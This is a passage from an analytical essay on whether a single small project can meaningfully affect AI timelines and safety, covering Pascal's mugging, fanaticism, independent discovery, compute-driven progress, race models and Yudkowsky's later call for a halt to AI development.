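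On his assumptions, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. When the risk is low, one percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of about five months. On the impersonal view, the same point is worth a delay of 10 million years, roughly 25 million times as long. A project's leaders need to decide whose lives count before they can judge whether a year's delay is trivial or serious.

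The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as mostly favouring haste, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work. The 97 per cent figure is also a break-even point for an average, and many people would refuse a 97 per cent chance of dying this year in return for a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years. Some of Bostrom's later models partly account for this reluctance by giving less weight to each added year.

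### Pascal's mugging

On the impersonal view, the numbers in the publicity chain hardly seem to matter. Bostrom's lower estimate allows about 10²³ people to live at any one time, or about 10³⁰ over a billion years if each lives for a century. A one in a million chance of securing that future is worth 10²⁴ expected lives. If the chain were too optimistic by a factor of a thousand trillion, that would still leave a billion, far more than the 1,000 that the health charity could save. A tenfold error decided the earlier comparison, but an error of almost any size would leave this result the same. The project should worry that evidence about the links can no longer change the answer.

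Decision theorists study the problem in a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that paying has the higher expected value. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, though the mugger needs only a very large finite number. Yudkowsky introduced the case in *Pascal's Mugging*, where he admitted he had no satisfactory resolution.

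An obvious defence is to let the probability fall at least as fast as the claim grows, so that a threat to twice as many people is at most half as credible. Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* describes a problem with this. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a one followed by a googol of zeros) and you give him less than one chance in a googolplex. He then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. You would apparently still have to think he was a fraud, because no evidence that reaches human senses is strong enough to overcome such a low starting probability.

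A newly famous project could face a milder version of the mugger's argument. A publicity consultant might offer it a media course for $50,000 and argue that, with 10³⁰ lives at stake, even a tiny chance that the course helps is worth the fee. A competitor who teaches the opposite lessons could make the same argument, and neither would have given any evidence that their course works.

### Rough estimates and the Bayesian adjustment

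GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that a very rough estimate of a huge expected value should be corrected towards what such actions usually achieve. Karnofsky reasons that extremely valuable actions are rare, so an extreme estimate is more likely than a moderate one to come from a mistake. He therefore thinks people are wrong to act on the uncorrected figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

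The website BeerAdvocate makes this kind of correction when it ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Ranking by raw averages would put the beer with only three reviews first. BeerAdvocate doesn't explain why it adds ten reviews, and Karnofsky noted that for charities it is unclear what the average should cover.

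For actions whose value is uncertain, Karnofsky used a calculation by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a person's prior (their belief before seeing the estimate) is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is *X* with a standard error of *e*. The adjusted value is then *X*/(1 + *e*²), so an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 comes down to 5. In a mugging, the error is about as large as the claim, so the adjusted value is about *X*/(1 + *X*²), which is just under 1/*X* when *X* is large. Larger claims therefore have smaller adjusted values, with a claim of 10 worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

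This result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes values far from the centre almost impossible. Its height ten standard deviations out is about 10²² times lower than at its peak, so the model largely rules out extraordinary actions before any evidence is considered. Yet a few have happened, such as the campaign that eradicated smallpox. If instead the estimate is either correct, with probability *p*, or worthless, its expected value is *pX*, which keeps growing with *X* unless *p* shrinks faster. The two sides disagree about how quickly a claim should lose credibility as it gets larger.

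The correction is smaller if the prior makes extreme values more likely. Karnofsky noted that his analysis also works on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value. Suppose that most such projects shift the odds by around one in a billion, that this prior is uncertain by a factor of ten, and that the chain's estimate of one in a million is equally uncertain. The adjusted best guess is halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, at about one in 30 million. The expected value is higher, about one in 8 million, because it includes the small chance of a much larger effect. The expected number of lives saved falls from 8,000 to about 950, slightly fewer than the health charity would save. These figures are as invented as the earlier ones, but they show that the correction can be large enough to matter without eliminating the expected benefit.

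Karnofsky trusted his informal objections more than his formula. If the highest estimate always wins, nobody has much reason to check it, and charities would learn to announce impressive goals and disclose little. He imagined people who tried to control the weather because the estimated benefit was so high, and who never found it worthwhile to test whether they could. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly recommends giving less weight to an estimate on shakier ground, even when its author has already tried to correct for the uncertainty. A project that wants to rely on the power of one argument would do better to investigate the weakest step in that argument, perhaps by asking what happened to earlier projects funded by the same kind of donor, than to claim larger stakes.

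None of this rules out working on catastrophic risks. In later discussion Karnofsky agreed that a charity in this field could deserve support if it made a strong case for its likely impact. He objected to charities that argued only from how much was at stake.

### Fanaticism

Better estimates would still leave open whether to follow expected value when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a project knew it had exactly one chance in a trillion of securing 10³⁰ good lives, and could instead save 1,000 people for certain. Expected value favours the long shot by a factor of 10¹⁵. Philosophers call it fanaticism to hold that a tiny enough chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain modest good. Many people find this view absurd, but it is hard to reject.

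The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of swaps that begins with the certainty of saving ten people. Each swap makes the number saved ten times larger and reduces the probability of saving them by 1% of its current value. Each looks like a clear improvement, but after 2,000 swaps the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the swaps, however much larger the prize becomes, or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a swap timid and accepting the final gamble reckless.

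Hayden Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is the least bad of these choices. He thinks its opponents must either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability decide their choices. He adds that their decisions may depend on distant events they cannot affect, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Bradley Monton disagrees and recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the prize. He points to gambles in which someone who maximises expected value would give up everything for a prize they would almost certainly not win.

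Monton's rule would protect the project from the mugger, but it needs a threshold, and people who face many similar decisions can go wrong by ignoring the small probability in each. If a thousand small projects each have a one in a million chance of making AI safer, together they have about a one in a thousand chance. If every project rounds its own chance down to zero, nobody acts on the combined chance. A defender of thresholds could reply that the projects should adopt a policy as a group and judge it by its total probability, but little-known projects can seldom do this.

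Recent work on infinite values does not remove the difficulty. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones, to assign values to options whose expected value has no finite limit. One example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. Any finite price for the game is too low, because a version cut off after enough tosses is already worth more. The paper does not claim to solve the problem of fanaticism. It notes that, on many theories, any finite chance of an infinite good beats every finite good, and that large finite values cause similar trouble. Its author therefore doubts that the solution lies in how we handle infinity.

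### One in a thousand and one in a trillion

Defenders of work on AI safety usually reply that their probabilities are far higher than those in the thought experiments. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes at 99. The author's own estimate is perhaps 1 per cent. According to the paper, nobody in the field had put the chance at one in a sextillion (10²¹) and then argued that the size of the future made it matter. The author thinks people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100, and with practice even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves below one in a billion.

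The essay attributes this confusion to what it calls the optimizer's curse. Anyone who compares many options makes errors in estimating each one, and the option that looks best has probably been overestimated. The rougher the estimates, the larger this effect, so speculative plans tend to disappoint the people who choose them.

The reply is sound as a defence of taking AI risk seriously, but it gives less support to the power of one argument. The chance of a catastrophe may be 10 per cent while the chance that one project's press interviews prevent it is one in a million, and the argument depends on the second number. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also objected that critics who mention Pascal often have in mind the small probability that the future will contain septillions of people. If extinction soon is likely, that enormous future is less likely, and the comparison with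 Pascal becomes more apt.

Yudkowsky told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts. He thought that anyone who could not make the case for a medium probability should not bother, since multiplying a tiny chance by a vast impact tends to end a discussion that ought to continue. He thought his own work did not need such an argument because he believed that AI had a large probability of an extremely large impact and that people could do something about it. Anyone who makes the power of one argument but concedes that a single project's chance is small cannot use this defence.

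However, it is often reasonable to act on a small probability. Governments have spent more than $100 million tracking asteroids, although an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs has only about one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. Drivers wear seat belts on trips that have less than one chance in a million of killing them. Both estimates come from long records, of craters and of road accidents, and new evidence could change them. There is no such record for the publicity chain, so its one-in-a-million estimate deserves less trust than the asteroid estimate, even though the probability is a hundred times larger.

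We can distinguish an ordinary long shot from a Pascal's mugging by counting only the eight billion people now alive and checking whether the case still holds. A one in a thousand chance of saving them is worth eight million lives on average, which justifies a great deal of effort. At one in a million the figure is 8,000, and whether to act depends on how much effort is needed. At one in a trillion it is less than a hundredth of a life, so the case depends entirely on the enormous number of people who might live later. Someone who gives those people full weight may still accept the gamble.

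Yudkowsky said he had never used the formula directly, because when the advice was clear, it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten. If the advice was weak, or changed with minor adjustments to the model, he thought navigation was the wrong skill for the decision. His own example comes close to failing this test, because lowering the Singularity's chance under action 2 from 45 to 40 per cent would raise the threshold that *N* must exceed from half of *S* to all of it.

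The $5 million response fails this test too, because a tenfold error in one guess reverses the result. Counting the 10³⁰ future lives does not help. The result then holds despite almost any error in the size of the shift, but if the response makes a bad outcome slightly more likely instead of less, the same multiplication gives a loss of 10²⁴ lives. Cheap precautions do much better. If a project spends $1,000 on a day's preparation before its first interviews, it gives up the chance to donate that money to the health charity, where it would save about a fifth of a life. The expected benefit of the preparation is 8,000 lives, so it would remain worthwhile even if the chain were 10,000 times too optimistic, provided that it does more good than harm.

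## The objection that larger forces set the date

In the publicity chain, a project's response had a 1 in 20 chance of still making a difference when it matters. Many people would put that chance much lower for the date of the Singularity. They think worldwide research, money and hardware set the date, and that if one project fails, another will do the same work soon enough.

Yudkowsky included a version of this objection, Clemmensen's Law, among the rules of navigation in *The Plan to Singularity* itself. The law holds that the existing system is enough to carry technology to the Singularity, and that any non-radical change is "unlikely to advance or retard the event by much". A radical change would probably delay it because of the upheaval, even if the new system were more efficient. Yudkowsky phrased the rule as "Don't meddle", meaning it as a warning against getting sidetracked into social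 and political causes.

The rule fits awkwardly into a plan to bring AI forward by ten to fifteen years. Yudkowsky thought the plan was plausible because money could speed up AI fairly easily. He did not think this of uploading, which he expected around 2040 at the current pace and considered basically impossible to achieve before nanotechnology. Even for AI, he doubted that a private effort would be fast enough, and he wanted to start a whole industry. He also wrote that as long as intelligent life survived in the Solar System, someone would eventually code an AI. If so, any one project is highly replaceable, meaning that others would have done much the same thing soon afterwards.

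### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

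The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are attending to the problem. He added that historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists had been rediscovering this idea itself for at least a century and a half. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger claim from 1961 that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently, so a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. Many of the scientist Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

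Kelly (2010) takes this view further. He suggests that if technologies are inevitable, rerunning history would produce the same inventions in much the same order. Inventors would be interchangeable. He reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found this when he analysed Ogburn and Thomas's list.

If the same is true of AI, the project that builds the first seed AI changes the date only by the extra time someone else would have taken to build one. We can't learn how long that usually is from a list of coincidences, because the list leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both shared and unshared ideas. A survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 implied that a researcher had about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing the race to publish on any given project. In structural biology, where nearly every team submits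 its protein models to the same database, 2.9 per cent of the proteins had been worked out independently by more than one team. For US patents, the rate was about 0.02 per cent.

Clancy used these figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent each year, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. He warned that the yearly chance may change over time and may be different for important ideas.

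Wars offer another test, because they stop scientists on opposing sides from reading one another's work. During the First World War, the topics of papers from the two sides diverged more each year. The Cold War lasted much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had worked extensively on such problems.

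Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. Advanced AI is plainly one of the big ideas, and many well-funded groups are trying to build it, so if one project gives up, others will carry on. But a particular method of making AI safe could easily be an idea that people don't know will be big, especially if it makes no money and hardly anyone is looking for it. If Clancy's figures apply, it might well take 20 years for someone else to discover such a method.

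### Small insights and small groups

One project may also matter little because no single discovery contributes much to progress. Hanson blamed the failure of Engelbart's team on a lack of thousands of small insights, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much. He accepted that small teams had sometimes gained disproportionate power very suddenly, but could not recall one that had done so by rapidly improving its own tools.

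The critic Dale Carrico (2007), in *Still More on Superlativity*, objected to the idea of small groups with decisive power. He denied that the futures such groups dream of are "unilaterally achievable" by people on the margins of society. He argued that technology develops through conflict among many people with different interests, a process too complex and unpredictable for anyone to steer to a chosen end. He also thought that stories about superhuman AI satisfied needs that people usually take to religion, and that they encouraged believers to disregard politics and distrust democratic debate.

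Nick Tarleton, who defended the Singularitarians in the comments, answered that the dispute depends on the technical question of how many people and resources it takes to build superhuman AI. If it takes a state or a huge corporation, social and political forces will largely determine what happens. If a few skilled people with modest resources can do it, those forces matter much less. Tarleton believed the second situation was probably not too far off. He added that small groups might also get hold of technology that others had developed at great expense.

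Tarleton was right that nobody can determine how many people it takes to build an AI by examining the psychology of those who want to build it. But another participant pointed out that Singularitarians had not yet convinced the wider scientific community that such an AI was feasible at all, let alone that a small group could build it.

A third commenter asked Carrico where activists should work instead, and how much one person at Greenpeace or UNICEF could improve the odds of a good future. People are replaceable there too, since a charity that loses one applicant can usually hire another, but few conclude from this that charities achieve nothing.

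Despite his tone, Carrico also conceded that a small group could have large effects that it did not plan. He wrote that futurist subcultures *should* have a negligible influence on technology, and explained that he could not write "will" because a marginal movement of market fundamentalists had, in his opinion, already reshaped the world. He thought that talk of superintelligence was also influencing the present, by feeding hype, fear and contempt for the public's judgement. He denied that a small group could bring about the future it planned, but the power of one argument requires only that the group can have large effects, planned or not.

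### Compute and money

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) partly answer Tarleton's question in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they estimated how much of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning came from the amount of computation used to train it (compute), from technical progress that all developers shared, and from the developer's own methods.

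For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, a version of Meta's Llama 2. Shared technical progress over the period had the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A small project with a clever idea and little money would have struggled to match the best models.

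Methods mattered much more among small models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. This helps the small groups that Tarleton had in mind, though they reach a given level only after the leaders do.

The study has some weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind several leading models, although their main result held without those estimates. They also left out reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering. When they added ten, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

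Even good ideas may help the largest developers most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, under its own assumptions, that two innovations account for 88 per cent of the gains in training efficiency at 2023 levels of compute. One was the transformer, which replaced an older kind of language model, and the other was a better way of dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both save more when the developer has more compute, so a small project that published a method like these would mostly help its bigger rivals. But if two innovations account for so much, Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights doesn't fit this part of the field very well.

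Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked compute directly to the date. They used the "time horizon" measure from the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, slower growth in compute slows the growth of the time horizon in proportion. When they applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. They describe this scenario as mainly illustrative.

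The model can also be used to estimate how much "by much" is in Clemmensen's Law. OpenAI's compute and its time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so its compute also doubled roughly every seven months. Suppose the whole field was growing at this rate, and a newly famous project attracted enough new investment to raise the field's compute permanently by 1 per cent. Every milestone would arrive about three days earlier, because that is how long compute takes to grow by 1 per cent. Doubling the field's compute would bring milestones forward by only seven months. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the extra 1 per cent would bring them forward by about ten days.

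Money that a project wins from a rival doesn't change the date, because it leaves total investment unchanged. To move the date by years, publicity would have to change how fast investment grows, as many observers think ChatGPT did.

These calculations assume that compute, not a shortage of researchers, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress no longer needs more hardware. A seed AI would improve itself in this way, so their model is not evidence against seed AI. Anyone who expects one project to build a seed AI has no reason to accept the three-day figure, but they still need other evidence that a small team could build it.

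### A race between projects

A simple model of a race shows more exactly what the two sides disagree about. Its numbers are only illustrations. Suppose that *n* independent projects are trying to build the first superhuman AI, and that project *i* has a constant yearly rate of success *r*ᵢ. Let *R* be the sum of all the rates. Then:

- expected wait for the first success = 1/*R*
- chance that project *i* is first = *r*ᵢ/*R*

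If ten projects each have a rate of 1 per cent a year, *R* is 10 per cent and the expected wait is 10 years. If sudden fame lets one project double its rate, *R* rises to 11 per cent, the wait falls to 9.1 years, and that project's chance of being first rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If there are instead 100 projects at 0.1 per cent a year each, the expected wait is again 10 years, but doubling one project's rate shortens it only to 9.9 years and raises that project's chance of being first from 1 to 2 per cent.

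Believers in larger forces think the world is like the second case, or has even more projects. Yudkowsky's original hopes make more sense in the first case. The number of serious competitors depends on what it costs to compete, and the evidence on compute suggests that there are few at the front, which would give each more influence, but also that a little-known project is unlikely to be one of them.

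The model treats projects as independent, but they read the same papers, hire from one another and react to one another's success. For the same ten projects, the table compares several ways one famous project might affect the rest.

| What the famous project does | Expected wait | Its chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 years | 10% |
| Doubles its own rate | 9.1 years | 18% |
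| Doubles its rate, and each rival responds by working 10% faster | 8.4 years | 17% |
| Doubles its rate with staff and money taken from rivals, who slow down by the same total | 10 years | 20% |
| Publishes a method that makes every project 10% faster | 9.1 years | 10% |

Publishing a method that speeds everyone up by a tenth brings the date forward as much as doubling the project's own rate does. With 100 projects, publishing the method would still bring the date forward by almost a year, while doubling the project's rate would bring it forward by about five weeks. A project can therefore influence the date far more through what it shares than through its own chance of winning. But if a competitor would have released the same method a year later, publishing it now brings the date forward by only about a month.

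The model's assumption of constant success rates is also a problem. Suppose nobody can succeed until a new generation of chips arrives in 15 years, and that each of the ten projects then succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. The expected wait is 15.2 years. If one project doubles its rate, the expected date is only about a week earlier, but that project's chance of being first rises from 10 to 18 per cent. When progress is correlated in this way, a single project can barely change the date but can still affect the order in which projects succeed.

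### Rare but large effects

Clemmensen's Law describes what usually happens, but expected value is an average over all outcomes. In the race with ten projects at 1 per cent, any given project has a 90 per cent chance of not being first, which leaves the date unchanged, and a 10 per cent chance of winning, which brings the date forward by the 11.1 years the other nine would still have needed on average. Its expected effect is therefore 1.1 years, which is exactly how much longer the expected wait would be if the project had never existed.

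The same reasoning applies whenever people act only after something passes a threshold. If a cloud company orders chips in batches of 1,000, a project that needs ten will usually find spare capacity. About one time in 100, though, its request will make the company order another batch, so on average the project adds ten chips to the world's supply. Similarly, a fiftieth signature on an open letter could achieve nothing or be the one that persuades a minister to act.

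This reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the project could be anywhere in relation to the threshold. If half the cloud company's chips are already idle, the chance of triggering an order and the average effect are both close to zero. The reply also works only if the rare effect is large. In the example with the new chips, the second project would finish less than three months after the first on average, so even the winner would have brought the date forward by an average of less than three months. The current race looks more like this example than the one in which rivals take 11 years, because the leading developers depend on similar hardware and methods.

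The second half of Clemmensen's Law raises a further difficulty. If radical changes usually cause delay, the rare large effects will mostly be delays too. A project that hoped to hasten the Singularity could not assume that its actions would, on average, bring it sooner.

### Why safety is harder to replace

In Yudkowsky's race between AI and nanotechnology, it mattered which came first, and a lead of a few months would have been enough if the two had been level. The same is true of a race between careful and careless AI projects. A small push can change who wins only if the leaders are close, as they are when they all depend on the same chips.

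Suppose the careful project in the ten-way race has a 90 per cent chance of producing a Friendly AI, and each of its rivals has a 50 per cent chance. The overall chance of a Friendly AI is then 54 per cent. If the careful project uses its fame to attract staff and money from its rivals, as in the fourth row of the table, the chance rises to 58 per cent and the expected date stays the same. If the careful project gave up, another project would still build the AI eventually, but probably with less care. Its rivals can therefore replace its contribution to the date much more easily than its contribution to safety.

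Even in the race with 100 projects, if the careful one doubled its rate, it would raise the chance of a Friendly AI by about 0.4 percentage points and bring the date forward by about five weeks. On Bostrom's impersonal scale, the gain in safety is worth almost four million years of delay. For someone who counts only people alive now, it is worth about two months of delay, which is more than the five weeks gained but not overwhelmingly more.

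A project can affect safety without winning if it sets a standard early. Yudkowsky compared the AI architecture he hoped to release with HTML and TCP/IP, the formats and rules on which people built the web. A small team can write such a standard before an industry exists, and changing it afterwards is expensive, as with railway gauges. One reason Hanson listed why a competitor may pull ahead is that users sometimes prefer to have the same product as everyone else, regardless of its quality. If a newly popular project designed an easily inspected format for recording AI agents' actions, later developers might keep it because so much software already used it. Without it, they might have built equally powerful agents in the same year, but with records that nobody could read. A large company might also ignore the project's format and impose its own.

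Commercial incentives are another reason to expect less duplication in safety work than in capabilities work. A company that makes its AI more capable can usually sell the improvement, so several companies are likely to be working on any promising idea. It may not be able to sell a safety improvement, particularly if the people who benefit are not its customers. Fewer people will therefore be looking for one, which makes the low rates of rediscovery that Clancy found more relevant. This argument is weaker for safety measures that customers want, such as preventing an agent from deleting their files, because competitors also have good reason to develop those.

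The advantage for safety also depends on how rivals respond. Suppose they speed up by a tenth when the careful project becomes famous, as in the third row of the table, partly by skipping tests. Suppose also that skipping tests lowers their chance of producing a Friendly AI from 50 to 45 per cent. The careful project is now much more likely to win than before, but the overall chance of a Friendly AI falls from 54 per cent to just under 53.

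## The objection that a project cannot judge its own influence

In the last version of the race, the careful project's fame made a Friendly AI slightly less likely because rivals started to skip tests. The project would have had to decide how to respond to publicity before it knew what its rivals would do. It might also overestimate how much depends on its choice, and other projects might face the same choice without knowing about one another.

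### Overestimating one's importance

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* quotes Yudkowsky on what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague would watch for a second Yudkowsky who could take over the project. At the time, Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could. Far more people have believed they were the most important person working on a problem than can have been right, though such a claim may be true, since somebody has to be that person.

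The philosopher William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to whole periods of history in his essay "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" He asks whether people today are better placed to influence the long-run future than anyone else who will ever live. If humanity lasts another million years, there will be 10,000 more centuries, so before looking at any evidence we should think it very unlikely that ours is the most influential. He also argues that influence depends on knowledge. People a few hundred years ago understood too little to improve the distant future reliably, and our descendants will probably understand more than we do. MacAskill accepts that the present may be unusually influential, but doubts that we have good enough reasons to rank it first.

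Toby Ord and others replied that it is a mistake to give every century the same chance. An early generation can destroy the future or settle it permanently, while a late one may never exist, or may find everything important already decided. If each century brings a 1 per cent chance that humanity's course becomes fixed for good, the chance that this happens in the first century is a hundred times higher than one in 10,000.

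A decisive century could still contain thousands of projects that make no difference. Hanson proposed a way to account for this when discussing Pascal's mugging. If one person can decide the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* can be in that position, so your prior probability of being that person should be no higher than about 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It cancels the size of the stakes, because a 1/*N* chance of helping *N* people helps one person on average. A project that claimed to decide the fate of 10³⁰ future people would have to start from a probability of about one in 10³⁰ that the claim was true.

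Evidence can overcome a prior as low as this. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has about one chance in 10⁶⁸, yet anyone can learn the order by looking through the pack. Overcoming a penalty of one in 10³⁰ takes about as much information as the results of 100 coin tosses. Yudkowsky's giant silhouette could not convince anyone because the number of lives in that story was unimaginably larger than 10³⁰.

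If somebody says that a shuffled pack of cards came out in perfect order, a trick is more likely than luck. A project's belief in its own importance deserves the same suspicion, because vanity and the need to raise money produce that belief in projects that don't matter. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 obscure AI projects will be decisive, and that its founders are certain of this from the start. If the founders of one in ten of the other projects are equally certain, the certainty is mistaken in about 1,000 projects and correct in one. Sudden fame would be better evidence. If the decisive project is sure to become famous and only one in 1,000 of the others does, a famous project has about a 1 in 11 chance of being decisive.

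Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, published *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* in 2012 to answer a critical review by Holden Karnofsky. In the comments, one participant warned against calling a claim improbable just because its consequences would be large. Global warming has enormous consequences, but believing in it does not require extraordinary evidence, because standard physics already predicts that carbon dioxide traps heat. Another participant thought that people who demand extraordinary evidence are often asking for proof that the claim is not a scam. This suspicion is more reasonable for a charity's claims than for claims about carbon dioxide, because donors usually hear about a charity's importance from the charity itself.

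According to a commenter on the 2010 post, Yudkowsky had a policy of thinking about the technical problem and "not worrying about how important or unimportant that makes me". That may be a good way to do research, but it doesn't help a project decide how much effort to put into an interview, which under the "power of one" argument depends on how important the project is.

Opinions from outside the project are more useful. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype and supported the Institute, quoted Moshe Looks in a conversation with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn described Looks as Google's lead developer of general AI, and said Looks had urged other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". In the comments on Muehlhauser's reply, one person saw no evidence that anyone likely to create an AI soon had been talked out of it. Another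 mentioned Looks as a Google researcher who had become quite safety-conscious. Looks's remarks are good evidence that the Institute had reached someone who mattered, but they don't show whether he built anything differently as a result.

### Not knowing which way the effect runs

A project could be right about its importance and still do harm. The philosopher James Lenman raised a much more general form of this problem in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seemed plainly good, and the bandit could not have foreseen the result. Lenman argued that many ordinary acts have effects that spread for centuries, largely by changing which people are born, and that we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. He concluded that if the rightness of an act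 depends on all its consequences, we almost never know which acts are right.

In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", Hilary Greaves agrees that we cannot know the total but thinks this is often not a problem. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value and he can go by what he foresees. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness, which is harder to deal with, arises when there are definite reasons to expect large good effects, equally definite reasons to expect large bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

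Fame for an AI project is a case of complex cluelessness. It may attract careful researchers, but it may also show careless rivals which methods work. Let *p* be the probability that the good effects outweigh the bad, and suppose that the possible gain and loss are both of size *v*. The expected value of seeking fame is then (2*p* − 1)*v*. If *p* is exactly one half, the expected value is zero, so any small known benefit, such as a $1,000 speaking fee, is enough to favor seeking fame. But if the project can only say that *p* is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value could be anywhere from −0.2*v* to 0.2*v*. The $1,000 then doesn't settle the decision, because *v* may be a large share of the value of the whole future.

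Complex cluelessness is also a problem for Crowley's defence of uncertain donations on the GiveWell blog, because a donor may have no single expectation to act on. One reply is that anyone who has to act must settle on a best guess. If that guess is 0.51, seeking fame has the higher expected value. But the project might have guessed 0.49 on another day, and with stakes this large, the recommendation would have changed from seeking all possible publicity to avoiding it.

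A better reply is to look for actions whose effects depend less on *p*. A project can correct false statements about its work, or learn what happened to similar projects before it calls a press conference. The long-run effects of these actions are also unknown, but there is usually less reason to expect harm from them than from publishing code, which nobody can take back.

### Yudkowsky's reversal on speed

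In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky did not guarantee that the plan was perfect or claim any authority for it. He believed only that publishing it would prove better than not publishing it. Even that is a claim about whether the plan's influence would be good or bad, and the plan aimed to bring seed AI forward to 2010, or preferably 2005.

The uncertainty Yudkowsky allowed for was about dates. He thought that AI and nanotechnology might both develop at a more relaxed pace, and he warned against counting either on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. None of his scenarios involved danger from speed itself. If nanotechnology was near, the Institute had to hurry, and if it was far off, hurrying was at worst unnecessary.

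He later came to think it was. In 2023, after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, he wrote in *Time* magazine that six months would be nowhere near enough. He said that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take 30 years or more, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems. He had also reversed his position on government, since he now wanted governments to impose and enforce a ban, while the plan had told Singularitarians to prepare to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if opposition failed.

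Yudkowsky aimed to prevent human extinction in both documents, but his estimates of two risks changed. Suppose that bringing AI forward by a year reduces the risk of a nanotechnological war by *w* percentage points, but raises the risk of an unfriendly AI by *s* points because researchers have a year less to prepare. The net benefit is *w* − *s*. If *w* is 8, as his early forecast implied, and *s* is zero, the net benefit is 8 points. If nanotechnological weapons are not coming, *w* is zero, and if *s* is 2, the net benefit is −2 points. By Yudkowsky's later estimates, a donor who read the plan in 2000 and gave money to hasten AI would have paid for a net increase in risk.

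He had set *s* so low because he feared delay and, early on, trusted superintelligent minds to be ethical. A group that shared these assumptions could have refined its forecasts of nanotechnology for years without discovering that it was pushing in the wrong direction. It would have done better to ask which single belief, if false, would turn the plan's benefits into harms.

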